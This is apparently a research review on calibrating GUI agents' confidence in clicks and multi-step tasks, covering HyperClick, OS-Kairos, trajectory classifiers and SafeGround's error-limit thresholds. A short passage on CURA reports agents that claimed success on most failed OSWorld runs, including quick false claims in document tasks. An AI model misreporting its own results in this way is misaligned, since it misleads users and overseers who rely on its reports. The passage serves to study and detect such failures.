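An agent deciding whether to act needs the chance that its click will work, and a click near the edge of a button still works. A high T does carry some information that plain correctness lacks, since a click near the middle has more room for error.

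The first version of the HyperClick paper tested four targets on ScreenSpot-Pro. The table's second and third columns follow from the formula for T, and the fourth is the measured accuracy.

| Target for hits | T at the middle of a side | Average T if hits are spread evenly | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere (plain correctness) | 1 | 1 | 47.7 |
| Gaussian, σ = half the box | 0.61 | 0.73 | 48.0 |
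| Gaussian, σ = a quarter of the box | 0.14 | 0.36 | 48.2 |
| Gaussian, σ = a sixth of the box | 0.01 | 0.17 | 45.7 |

Zhang and colleagues chose the third target because it had the highest accuracy. It beat plain correctness by half a percentage point, or about eight clicks out of 1,581. In the revised paper, plain correctness reaches 92.7 per cent on ScreenSpot-v2, one point below the first version's main result there. These comparisons measure only accuracy, so they don't show which target produces the better confidence. Plain correctness seems the better default for anyone who wants a probability, since it is nearly as accurate.

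### Training data and accuracy

Zhang and colleagues trained the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL for one pass through the data on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. The first version of the paper gives the size of the training set as about 30,000 samples, but the sources it lists add up to 51,021, and the revision gives about 50,000. Most of the samples come from the data used to train the OS-Atlas model (26,114) and from ShowUI-Web, a set of web pages (19,172).

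To choose the samples, the researchers ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the candidate tasks and selected the ones where it clicked in the wrong place. They ran the model on each of these eight more times with random sampling and kept the correct results. They also added an equal number of tasks that the model got right the first time, to teach it the output format before reinforcement learning began.

This selection may cause overconfidence. It removes every task that the model failed nine times in a row, so the agent rarely trains on tasks where a calibrated confidence would be near zero. ScreenSpot-Pro probably contains many such tasks, because the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B is wrong on about three-quarters of it.

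The training doesn't seem to hurt accuracy. HyperClick-7B reaches 48.2 per cent on ScreenSpot-Pro, up from a published 26.8 per cent for the original model, and 93.7 per cent on ScreenSpot-v2, up from 88.8. Little of this gain probably comes from the confidence reward. GUI-G², an earlier method of the same size that uses a Gaussian reward for clicks and doesn't train confidence, reaches 47.5 and 93.3 per cent. In the first version's ablation, the format reward alone gave 47.5 per cent on ScreenSpot-Pro. That reward contains no information about where the right control is, so most of the improvement in that experiment must have come from something else, perhaps the initial examples.

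### Is the trained confidence calibrated?

The first version of the paper calls HyperClick's confidence "well-calibrated". Its main evidence is that accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rises with the confidence threshold. The percentages below seem to be the share of clicks above each threshold that are correct, as for the untrained models.

| Minimum stated confidence | HyperClick-3B (%) | HyperClick-7B (%) |
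|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| 0.5 | 70.6 | 61.3 |
| 0.75 | 76.0 | 64.6 |
| 0.9 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| 0.95 | 78.0 | 78.7 |

This is far better than the untrained models, none of which got above 41 per cent at the highest threshold. The rising percentage shows that the trained confidence helps separate correct clicks from wrong ones, but the confidence is still poorly calibrated. When HyperClick-7B reports a confidence of at least 0.95, it is wrong about one time in five.

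The revised paper says the target is "not intended to be an absolute probability". This describes a Gaussian target accurately and is more careful than the first version's claim, but it doesn't explain the errors. The best confidence to report under this target is never higher than the chance of a hit, so an agent that had learned the target would be correct at least 95 per cent of the time when it stated 0.95 or more. HyperClick's most confident clicks are instead overconfident. The likely causes are incomplete learning, the selection of training tasks, and the difference between the training software and ScreenSpot-Pro.

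Part of the fall in ECE also comes from more accurate clicks. If Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average confidence had stayed at its estimated 0.85 while accuracy rose from 22.5 to 48.2 per cent, the ECE would still have fallen from 0.631 to about 0.37. That is about two-thirds of the total drop, assuming that the ECE of 0.249 belongs to the 7-billion-parameter version and that the model's accuracy is similar in both versions of the paper.

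For selective execution, the most important missing number is how many clicks pass each threshold. The table gives only an upper limit. HyperClick-7B gets 48.2 per cent of all clicks right and 78.7 per cent of those above 0.95, so at most 48.2 / 78.7 = 61 per cent of its clicks can be above 0.95. The share could also be 5 per cent, and the agent would then ask for help on almost every click. At a threshold of 0.5, the same calculation gives at most 58 per cent for HyperClick-3B and 79 per cent for HyperClick-7B. HyperClick-3B therefore holds back at least two clicks in five at that threshold, which may be why it does better there despite its lower overall accuracy. An accuracy-rejection curve would show each model's accuracy at every rejection rate, and it needs only the confidence and outcome of each click.

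Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the confidence is stable. They fixed the agent's click, had the model write the confidence eight times at a temperature of 1.0, and found an average variance of about 0.02 for both sizes. This is a standard deviation of about 0.14, enough to move many clicks across a threshold. In normal use the agent runs at a temperature of 0, which removes this variation but doesn't make the confidence correct.

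### Results with plain correctness on text tasks

Damani and colleagues' experiments give a better idea of how well a plain-correctness reward can work, though they used only text. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from a modified version of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from several paragraphs, then tested it on held-out HotpotQA questions and six other datasets.

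| Training and source of confidence | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier reward, stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

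Accuracy on HotpotQA was almost the same with the Brier reward (62.1 per cent) as without it (63.0). The ECE of 0.03 shows that a model can learn to state calibrated confidence on the kind of task it trains on. On other datasets the ranking held up well, but the ECE rose to 0.21, close to HyperClick's on ScreenSpot-Pro. HyperClick may have a similar problem with unfamiliar software. Measuring its ECE on held-out clicks from its own training sources would help to show whether it does.

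The trained models in this study also wrote an analysis of their uncertainty before giving a number. Without this analysis, ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 elsewhere. HyperClick has no such step. Adding one after the click would slow each action but wouldn't interfere with the choice of coordinates.

The methods may rank differently on clicks. The linear probe does badly here, with an AUROC of 0.55, while probes in the benchmark by Kumar and colleagues usually beat every other kind of score.

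In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained text-based agents to state at each step whether the whole task would succeed. The form of the reward made little difference to how well the reports ranked successes above failures. On a simulated shopping site, six forms gave AUROCs between 0.820 and 0.882 with overlapping intervals, compared with 0.559 for training without any confidence reward. One of the six, the plain-distance penalty that favours extreme reports, could still reach 0.839 because AUROC ignores the scale of the reports.

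The choice of training algorithm mattered more. With the same reward, GRPO reached 0.613 and 0.676 in two runs, while a variant that compares each output with the average of the others in its group reached 0.801 and 0.876. HyperClick uses GRPO, so its confidence might improve with a different algorithm and no new data.

Hathidara also found that training on the same shopping site lowered the AUROC of average token entropy to 0.430, worse than guessing, because the model had become most certain of its words at steps in tasks that failed. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.850 after the same training. A developer who trains an agent to state its confidence should retest its token scores before using them alongside stated confidence.

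### Independent tests and later work

HyperClick's results come from its developers, and the two main comparisons of click confidence published since then don't include it. Kumar and colleagues tested four open-weight models, none of which is a HyperClick model. In the PACE paper, Li and colleagues mention HyperClick as a method that requires retraining but don't use it as a baseline. The stated-confidence scores they tested came from prompting agents that lacked this training, so the poor results for those scores aren't evidence against HyperClick.

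Related work from 2026 has different training goals. Liu and colleagues use the confidence in the coordinate tokens to improve clicks, but don't train the confidence itself. *Don't Act Blindly* (2026) trains an agent to judge whether its last action had the expected effect on the screen, with a heavy penalty for claiming an effect that didn't happen. This can catch a failed click, but it happens after the action, too late to stop a payment. *SAVOR* (2026) is closer in method. It trains a vision-language model using GRPO, with a Brier penalty based on plain correctness and a bonus for low ECE within each group of outputs. But it aims to reduce false statements about images, so how well the same reward would work for clicks remains an open question.

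HyperClick also needs much more labelled data than the alternatives. It uses tens of thousands of labelled boxes, while a probe can work with a few hundred and PACE needs none. The training must be repeated for each new base model, and users of an API-only model depend on its developer to do it. However, the probes were trained on clicks from ScreenSpot-Pro, the same benchmark used to test them, while HyperClick's listed training sources don't include it. HyperClick's confidence therefore faced a harder test, and a fair comparison would train the probe on HyperClick's data as well.

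## What is known about keystrokes, menu selections and sequences of actions?

Very little is known about calibration for anything other than a single click. Several studies break accuracy down by kind of action, and a few predict whether a whole task will succeed. But no published study seems to report ECE or AUROC separately for keystrokes, scrolls or typed text, either on phones or on the web.

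A misplaced click is seldom what makes a task fail. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The agent had actually failed in 122 of them, and the researchers looked for the earliest decisive mistake in each. That mistake was a click on the wrong place or control in only 9 runs, a planning mistake in 43, and repeating an action that had no effect in 36. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen showed "No Results". Each of those clicks may have hit its target, so a well-calibrated confidence score for each click could have stayed high throughout.

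### Why the next step is hard to mark

A click benchmark specifies which control to click, but an agent that chooses its own next step may have several good options. *GTA1* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants all italic text set to 14 point. The candidates for one step include clicking a settings button, using a keyboard shortcut and clicking a "Format..." button, and more than one route could lead to the goal.

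Datasets of recorded steps usually count an action as correct only if it matches what the annotator did. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) describes typical rules for two phone datasets, AndroidControl and AITZ. A click must land in the target box, a scroll must go in the annotated direction, and typed text must match the annotation. An agent that uses the search box where the annotator scrolled gets no credit, even if searching is faster. Text matching has a similar problem, since "9:00" and "9 am" may both work in a calendar, while one changed character in a file name can make the task fail.

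Token probabilities are also harder to interpret for typed text than for clicks. If a model divides its probability equally between two search queries that return the same results, neither can have a probability above 0.5, even though the agent is almost sure to succeed. The same thing happens with click coordinates, but the target box defines which of them are equally good, and there is no equivalent for typed text.

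Other rules are too lenient. Under the same paper's separate grounding measure, a click is correct if it lands within 14 per cent of the screen width from the target point. On a phone 1,080 pixels wide, that is 151 pixels, so a tap on the neighbouring menu item can pass.

Another option is to have a model judge whether each step makes sense. *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) prompts GPT-4o to do this for nine kinds of Android action, including typing, scrolling and going back. A judge can accept alternatives the annotator never tried, but its mistakes become errors in the labels.

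### Choosing a menu item and hitting it

Suppose a user wants a spreadsheet saved as a PDF and the File menu is open. The agent has a confidence of 0.6 that Export is the right item, 0.3 for Save As and 0.1 for Print, so it chooses Export. Its clicks land on the item it has chosen 98 per cent of the time. If these numbers are calibrated, the action has a 0.6 × 0.98 ≈ 0.59 chance of being right.

In a click benchmark, the agent's instructions would be to click Export, so the score would reflect only the 0.98 chance that the click lands on it. Using 0.98 as confidence in the whole action would overstate the true chance of success, 0.59, by almost 0.4. Perfect aim would raise that chance only to 0.60. If Save As can also write a PDF, both menu items are right, and 0.6 is too low because the agent has divided its confidence between them.

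This doubt can appear in different tokens, depending on what the agent writes. If the agent writes "click Export" before the coordinates, the doubt appears in the probability of "Export", and the digits that follow can all have high probability. A score computed only from the coordinate tokens would then not reflect the doubt.

If the agent writes only coordinates, its uncertainty about which menu item to choose appears in the digits. Suppose the three rows are at y = 263, 213 and 283. The hundreds digit is always 2, so the choice depends on the tens digit, which has an entropy of 0.90. The place-weighted score PACE gives that digit less than 5 per cent of the total weight. If the other digits are certain, the weighted entropy is only 0.04, so place weighting can make an agent look nearly certain when it is unsure which of several neighbouring menu items to choose.

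Some agents do not use coordinates at this stage. *Uncertainty-Aware GUI Agent* (2025) represents a click as an action type plus an element chosen from a list, so a confidence score over that list would cover only the choice of element. Keystrokes have no position. In the system Yang and colleagues describe, a key press runs without the model that locates controls, so a click score does not apply to it.

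Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, plans to compute separate confidences for planning, tool choice and tool arguments in agents that call software tools rather than use graphical interfaces. Even for tool use, Mao finds no existing work on how confidence over a task varies by action type.

### Accuracy varies by kind of action

AndroidControl has two versions. According to *UI-AGILE* (2025), the Low version gives the agent an instruction for each step, while the High version gives it only the overall goal. The High version therefore tests whether the agent can choose an action as well as execute it.

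*T2T Technical Report* (2026), which trains an agent on video tutorials, reports results for 7,846 steps of the Low version. The base model gets 89.5 per cent of clicks right but only 19.1 per cent of scrolls. Training raises scroll accuracy to 64.6 per cent and leaves click accuracy almost unchanged at 88.6 per cent. The order is reversed on the High version, where models in *Don't Act Blindly* get 68 to 81 per cent of scrolls right and three of them get 27 to 45 per cent of clicks right. The two papers test different models, so the size of the difference between versions means little. Still, it makes sense that click accuracy would fall more when the agent has only a goal, since it must choose among many controls on a screen but only four scroll directions.

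An average over all actions can hide very poor calibration on particular types of action. The base model in the T2T report gets 72.6 per cent of all steps right. If it gave every step a confidence of 0.726, its overall ECE would be zero, but it would be underconfident by 17 points on clicks and overconfident by 53 points on scrolls.

### OS-Kairos

*OS-Kairos* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is the main attempt to attach a confidence score to every kind of action. Its phone agent writes a score from 1 to 5 after each action and asks for help if the score is below 4.

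The scores are learned by imitating GPT-4o's grades. The researchers ran an existing agent, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B, on real Android phones, using 1,000 instructions in English and Chinese. At each step GPT-4o, aided by a text-recognition model, chose its own action and graded the agent's. The phone carried out the agent's action if the grade was 5, and GPT-4o's otherwise. After checking and correcting the recordings, the researchers fine-tuned the agent on 800 of them to write the action and its grade as one piece of text. Unlike HyperClick's training, this has no reward for matching confidence to outcomes.

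The table shows success rates on the researchers' own test set and on two existing phone datasets, AITZ and Meta-GUI. A task counts as successful only if every step is correct.

| Success (%) | Own data, steps | Own data, tasks | AITZ, steps | AITZ, tasks | Meta-GUI, steps | Meta-GUI, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 61.4 | 14.3 | 33.7 | 0 | 23.6 | 0.4 |
| Same model, fine-tuned without confidence | 84.8 | 55.9 | 58.3 | 11.2 | 84.3 | 57.3 |
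| OS-Kairos, with help | 95.9 | 88.2 | 87.5 | 24.5 | 96.4 | 87.7 |

OS-Kairos also chose the right kind of action in 99.88 per cent of steps on its own data. These results measure the agent combined with a perfect helper, because the evaluation replaced the agent's action with the recorded correct one whenever the confidence score was below 4. An agent that asked for help at every step would therefore score 100 per cent.

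The benefit of asking for help also depends on the helper. In a live test of 50 instructions, OS-Atlas-Pro-7B completed 26 per cent alone. OS-Kairos completed 32 per cent with help from GPT-4o and 70 per cent with help from a person.

Cheng and colleagues report how often the agent's score and GPT-4o's grade agreed on whether a step needed help, which does not measure calibration. On their own data, the two agreed 86.87 per cent of the time overall, 96.44 per cent for autonomous steps and a little over 70 per cent for steps involving intervention. These rates can average 86.87 only if the second group contains more than a third of all steps. The paper's definitions can be read to mean that this group is either the steps where the agent asked for help or the steps where it needed help. When Qwen-VL-Max replaced GPT-4o as the grader, overall agreement fell to 57.63 per cent. To measure calibration,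 the researchers would need the share of unaided actions that were correct at each score from 1 to 5.

The results still offer rare evidence about confidence by action type. The evaluation corrected every low-scoring step, so any remaining error must have had a score of 4 or 5. The next table shows these high-confidence errors as a share of all steps of each action type.

| Confident errors (%) | Clicks | Typed text | Scrolls | Button presses |
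|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data | 3.7 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 |
| AITZ | 10.5 | 27.2 | 8.8 | 26.5 |
| Meta-GUI | 3.3 | 4.7 | 0.6 | 0 |

The zeros on the researchers' own data mean little, because the published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 9 scrolls and 7 button presses. AITZ is more informative. The fine-tuned model without confidence scoring got 41 per cent of clicks and 56 per cent of typed text wrong on that dataset. If OS-Kairos makes mistakes about as often before it gets help, its confidence score flags roughly three-quarters of the click errors but only half of the text errors. Some of those text errors may be acceptable wording that differs from the annotation, in which case the agent was right to be confident.

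### How wrong labels distort calibration

Dong and colleagues found that 23 of the 150 failure verdicts they audited were wrong (15.3 per cent, 95 per cent interval 10.4 to 22.0). In 16 cases the agent had completed the task, but the scoring program rejected it. The other 7 tasks were broken, such as a request for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery reading. The share of wrong verdicts ranged from 0 of 24 on WorkArena, a set of office tasks, to 5 of 23 on each of two web benchmarks, WebArena and AssistantBench. On OSWorld it was 10 of 57.

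A common cause is a valid solution that the benchmark's designers didn't foresee. XLANG, the group that maintains OSWorld, describes a task in which agents had to join two CSV files, but the instructions didn't specify what to do with the header rows. In another task, which the benchmark listed as impossible, agents used an extension to change a code editor's background.

These errors make a well-calibrated confidence score look overconfident. Suppose a benchmark records 500 successes and 500 failures, and 16 in every 150 recorded failures are really successes. Then about 553 runs actually succeeded, and the scoring program wrongly marked 53 of them, or 9.6 per cent, as failures. Now take 200 runs with a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.95. About 190 succeed, but the program marks 18 of those as failures, so the observed success rate is 0.86, and 18 of the 28 recorded failures are labelling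 errors. Recalibrating the score on these labels would lower 0.95 to 0.86 and make it underconfident.

Wrongly rejected runs also lower the measured AUROC. If the program rejects good runs regardless of their confidence, the score can't separate about 11 per cent of the recorded failures from successes. A score with a true AUROC of 0.90 would then have a measured AUROC of 0.893 × 0.90 + 0.107 × 0.5 = 0.86, and a perfect score would reach at most 0.95.

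The opposite error, recording a failure as a success, would hide overconfidence. Dong and colleagues sampled only recorded failures, so their audit can't show how common such errors are. Their own labels are also uncertain. On the 104 runs that both human groups reviewed, which included every run on which two AI judges disagreed, one group judged 13.5 per cent of the verdicts wrong and the other 20.2 per cent.

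*VeriCUA* (2026), which builds an agent to check other agents' work, found a similar problem on OSWorld. Its checker accepted 28 runs that the official program had marked as failed, but the official program was wrong about roughly 18 of them, so only about 10 were real false acceptances.

### From step confidence to task confidence

If errors are independent, an agent with a 0.95 chance of success at each of twenty steps has a 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 chance of getting them all right. To reach 0.90 over the task, it would need 0.995 at each step.

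Real errors tend to cluster. Suppose 80 per cent of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 0.99 per step, and 20 per cent are hard, with a rate of 0.79. The average is 0.95 per step, but the chance of completing a random twenty-step task is 0.8 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.2 × 0.79²⁰ = 0.66. Multiplying the average rates gives the wrong answer because success on earlier steps makes success on later ones more likely. After ten correct steps, the task is probably an easy one, and the chance of getting the next step right is about 0.985. Multiplication would be exact if each confidence were the probability that the step is right given that all the earlier ones were.

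OS-Kairos's test results hint that errors cluster in certain tasks. The fine-tuned model without confidence gets 84.8 per cent of steps right, and the test set has about 5.3 steps per task. If errors were independent, the model would complete about 42 per cent of tasks, but it completes 55.9 per cent. Differences in task length probably explain part of the gap, because short tasks succeed more often.

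Outside such datasets, a wrong step doesn't always cause the agent to fail the task. An agent that opens the wrong menu can close it again, so the chance of an error-free run is often lower than the chance of success.

Simple ways of combining the risks of individual steps can rank two tasks differently. In the table, one task has the same moderate risk at every step and the other has a single doubtful step.

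| Twenty steps | Product | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Nineteen at 0.99, one at 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.40 |

The second task looks slightly safer by the mean, even though it contains a step that will probably fail. The lowest value reflects that step but not the accumulated risk in the first task. Neither is a probability of task success, so both would need recalibration.

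### Learning a confidence from the whole run

A developer can train a classifier on complete runs (trajectories) instead of choosing a formula. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which computes 48 features from the token probabilities at every step. The features include how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, its values at the start and end, and the number of steps. A logistic regression then converts them into a probability that the task succeeded.

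They tested it on question answering, reasoning and GAIA, a set of open-ended research tasks, with agents that write code to use tools. None of these tests used a graphical interface. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the version that selects the most useful features had an ECE of 0.102 and an AUROC of 0.706, compared with 0.454 and 0.593 for stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set, its ECE was 0.031 and its AUROC was 0.644. The agent is usually wrong on that exam, so a constant low confidence would also have a small ECE. The labels came from an AI judge that agreed with human experts 90 to 95 per cent of the time, so labelling errors add some of the distortion described above.

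*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) uses activations instead. Its Action Representation Probe takes the last layer's activations at the end of each action, averages them over the run, reduces them to 64 numbers and fits a logistic regression. A second method, Latent Trajectory Dynamics, measures how far the activations move between steps. The paper tests both on three coding models in Bash, SQL and Python tasks, again without a graphical interface. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of model and environment.

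| Method | Mean AUROC | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated token probability | 0.554 | 0.036 |
| HTC | 0.697 | 0.055 |
| Latent Trajectory Dynamics | 0.697 | 0.056 |
| Action Representation Probe | 0.761 | 0.042 |

Token probability has the lowest ECE but distinguishes successes from failures barely better than guessing. The probe has the highest AUROC in eight of the nine combinations and is nearly as well calibrated. As with clicks, activations seem to contain information that token probabilities lack. But the probe averages over all the actions in a run, so these results don't show how well it would work halfway through a task, when a warning would be most useful.

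The closest evidence for graphical interfaces comes from *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent attempted 361 OSWorld tasks and fully completed 290. The agent declared success in 267 of the completed tasks and in 64 of the 71 failures. Treated as a yes-or-no confidence, that declaration has an AUROC of 0.51.

Token probability didn't help either. It predicted failure only because failed runs are longer, and counting the tokens in a run gave an AUROC of 0.802. CURA combines length with other signs of trouble, such as unexpected changes on the screen and phrases like "not working" in the agent's reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.828, but the difference from the token count could be due to chance. This casts doubt on whether HTC's results would carry over to graphical interfaces, though Kumar and colleagues don't report a test of HTC's full set of features.

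CURA can also raise an alarm during a run. At a threshold that gave false alarms on 6.6 per cent of successful runs, it caught 42 per cent of the failures, half of them at least 31 steps before the end. It worked best on long, repetitive failures. It caught no failures in the document and media-player tasks, where the agent typically finished quickly and wrongly claimed success.

In one document-editing task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan assumed the wrong text styles and would have scored 0.29. With a corrected plan, the same agent scored 0.99. Its behaviour looked normal both times, so detecting the mistake would have required checking the plan.

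## How can a score be turned into a probability or a limit on errors?

A developer can label a set of the agent's clicks as correct or wrong, then use the labels to fit a function that converts the raw score to a probability. The developer can also use the labels to choose a score threshold and show that the share of wrong clicks among those that pass it is unlikely to exceed some limit.

### Temperature scaling

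Temperature scaling adjusts confidences using a single number, the temperature T. It divides the log-odds of each confidence p, ln(p / (1 − p)), by T and converts the result back into a probability. A temperature above 1 pulls confidences towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. The developer chooses the T that makes the observed labels most probable.

Dividing by T leaves the order of the clicks unchanged, so the AUROC stays the same. It also leaves 0.5 at 0.5, so no confidence can move from one side of 0.5 to the other. This matters on specialist software, where an agent may be wrong more often than right. In the earlier example of ten clicks, four of the six rated 0.9 were correct, but only one of the four rated 0.6 was. The best temperature is about 4, which turns 0.9 into 0.63 and 0.6 into 0.53. The ECE falls from 0.28 to 0.13, but the clicks originally rated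 0.6 are still rated more likely to be right than wrong.

Platt scaling avoids this by also fitting a constant, which it adds to the log-odds. For these ten clicks, the constant alone is enough. Adding it divides all the odds by 4.5, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.25.

Temperature can also be applied earlier, to the logits of each coordinate digit, but rescaling the final score is simpler. Applying it to the digits doesn't move the greedy click, because the highest logit stays highest, but it can change how different clicks rank by confidence. Suppose one digit has probability 0.69 with a single rival, and another has 0.93 with nine equal rivals. At T = 2 the first falls to 0.60 and the second to 0.55, so the second now ranks lower. It is also unclear what to fit the temperature to, because a target box contains many correct positions and there is no single correct digit.

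### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression fits a step function instead of a single number. It sorts the labelled clicks by score and finds the probabilities that best match the labels without giving a higher score a lower probability. Where accuracy falls as the score rises, it groups neighbouring clicks and assigns them all the group's average accuracy.

Suppose a developer sorts 100 clicks into five groups of 20 by rising score, and the groups contain 6, 10, 9, 14 and 18 correct clicks. The accuracies are 0.30, 0.50, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90. Accuracy falls from the second group to the third, so the method merges those two into one group with an accuracy of 19 / 40 = 0.475 and keeps the others.

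Isotonic regression uses the order of the scores but not their values, so the raw score doesn't have to resemble a probability. It can take a negative PACE value as readily as a token probability, while temperature scaling needs a score with log-odds. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two clicks, but it does create ties. Two clicks on the same step of the fitted curve get the same probability even if their raw scores differ, so it makes sense to keep the raw score for ranking.

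This flexibility requires more data. With 20 clicks on a step, chance typically moves the measured accuracy by about 0.1. Before fitting the staircase, Kumar and colleagues replaced each score with its position in the distribution, which spreads out extreme scores. That can't help much with a shortage of labels, because it doesn't change the order of the clicks.

Isotonic regression fits a step function from scores to probabilities, and a step based on few examples is most misleading at the highest scores. If the 20 highest-scoring clicks are all correct, the method gives them a probability of 1. But an agent that gets 13.9 per cent of such clicks wrong would still get all 20 right 5 per cent of the time. For a payment or a deletion, the developer probably wants to know how high the error rate could plausibly be, as well as the best estimate.

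### How many clean clicks does a limit need?

The Clopper–Pearson bound gives a one-sided 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate of an agent's clicks. If X of n clicks were errors, the limit is the highest error rate at which X or fewer errors would occur at least 5 per cent of the time. Higher rates are rejected because they would produce so few errors less than 5 per cent of the time.

If 5 of 100 clicks are wrong, the observed error rate is 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the true rate is 10.2 per cent. If the true rate were 10.2 per cent, a sample of 100 clicks would contain five or fewer errors about one time in 20.

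If the error rate is 5 per cent, the chance that n clicks are all correct is 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.051 for 58 clicks and 0.049 for 59. Certifying a limit of 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence therefore takes at least 59 clicks without an error. Each error raises the number of clicks required.

| Limit on the error rate | Clicks needed with no errors | With 1 error | With 5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
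| 10% | 29 | 46 | 103 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 208 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 1,049 |

These are clicks that pass the threshold. If only a quarter of clicks pass, the developer has to label four times as many.

### How SafeGround picks its threshold

SafeGround, which Wang and colleagues published in February 2026, uses this bound in a procedure for selective execution. The developer runs the agent on labelled tasks and gives each click an uncertainty score based on how widely ten sampled clicks scatter over the screen. The procedure then tries each score as a threshold, counts the clicks at or below it and the errors among them, and computes the upper limit on the error rate. It keeps the highest threshold whose limit does not exceed the error rate the developer will tolerate.

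Once deployed, the agent carries out a click if its uncertainty is at or below the threshold. Otherwise it holds the click back or passes the task to a stronger model. If no threshold meets the limit, the procedure reports this to the developer before deployment.

This procedure doesn't depend on sampling and would work with any score, including PACE, which ranked clicks better than SafeGround's score did in the comparison by Li and colleagues. A better ranking puts fewer errors among the accepted clicks, so stricter error limits can be met.

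### Does the proof cover the choice of threshold?

The proof in SafeGround's appendix covers one fixed threshold. The procedure tries every threshold on the same labelled clicks and keeps the loosest that passes, which makes it more likely that a threshold that should fail will pass by chance.

Testing several thresholds makes a false pass more likely. Suppose an agent's true error rate is just over 5 per cent at every threshold, so any pass at a limit of 5 per cent is a mistake. The developer tries three thresholds, which accept 59, 93 and 124 of the labelled clicks and pass with at most zero, one and two errors respectively. Each has slightly less than a 5 per cent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 9.3 per cent. SafeGround tries up to 316 thresholds when it calibrates on a fifth of ScreenSpot-Pro.

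*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of at least one false pass in N independent tests as 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is 64 per cent for 20 tests. SafeGround's tests are far from independent because a loose threshold accepts all the clicks that a strict one does. Its chance of at least one false pass therefore grows much more slowly with the number of tests.

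SafeGround describes itself as an application of *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), a framework that already deals with this problem. The framework treats each threshold as a separate hypothesis test and requires a correction for the number of tests. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of wrongly certifying a threshold by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, certifying a 5 per cent limit on errors would then take 117 clicks without an error instead of 59.

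Fixed-sequence testing is less conservative. The developer decides the order of the thresholds before looking at the data, usually from strict to loose, tests each at the full 5 per cent level, and stops at the first failure. In the example with three thresholds, a false pass requires the first test to pass by luck, so the chance of one stays below 5 per cent. After a failure, SafeGround's algorithm goes on to looser thresholds and accepts any that pass.

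The order of testing matters because a stricter threshold isn't always safer. UI-TARS-7B-DPO, for example, was much less accurate on the top 5 per cent of its clicks, as ranked by PACE, than on the top 20 per cent. A sequence that started with the top 5 per cent would fail at the first test and certify no threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues allow several starting points and divide the 5 per cent chance of a wrong certification among them. Another option is to choose the threshold on one half of the labelled clicks and test it once on the other half.

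The gap in SafeGround's proof probably has a limited effect when the score ranks clicks well. The error rate then rises steadily as the threshold loosens, so a threshold that wrongly passes will tend to have an error rate only slightly over the limit. Still, the proof doesn't establish the stated 95 per cent confidence. Even a valid guarantee of this kind would allow one calibration set in 20 to produce a threshold that is too loose, so Wang and colleagues go too far when they claim on their project page that executed actions stay "strictly within that limit".

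### Which limits were attainable?

Wang and colleagues tested the threshold on six grounding models, using 100 random splits of ScreenSpot-Pro into calibration and test clicks. For all six, the average error rate among accepted clicks stayed below the chosen limit. This is encouraging, but the average could stay below the limit even if far more than 5 per cent of the splits exceeded it, because the Clopper–Pearson bound leaves a margin. With 100 accepted clicks and a limit of 34 per cent, for example, it allows at most 25 errors. Counting the splits that exceeded the limit would be a more direct test.

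The error limits are very loose. The results for the full system use limits between 34 and 50 per cent, and one of the models, GTA1-7B, can't meet any of those below 46 per cent. Even at the strictest limit, about one executed click in three may be wrong, which is too many for an agent that sends payments.

An error limit doesn't show how many correct clicks the agent withholds to meet it. Suppose 500 of 1,000 clicks are correct, and a threshold accepts 300, of which 30 are wrong. The error rate among accepted clicks is 10 per cent, but the agent has kept only 270 of its 500 correct clicks, or 54 per cent. Wang and colleagues call this share power and present it in graphs, without a table of values. At the same error limit, the agent keeps more correct clicks with their score than with average token probability. At a limit of 38 per cent, token probability often yields no valid threshold.

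Kumar and colleagues tried a related method, Conformal Risk Control, which keeps the error rate below the limit on average over many calibration sets, not in 95 per cent of them. They set the limit at 20 per cent. On ScreenSpot-Pro, only the scores that ranked clicks best could meet it without rejecting too many clicks, including two probes and a combination of token probability with agreement among samples. Every score could meet it on benchmarks like ScreenSpot-v2, but their four open-weight models get at most 12 per cent of clicks wrong on ScreenSpot-v2, so they would meet the limit without rejecting any.

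### Passing doubtful clicks to Gemini

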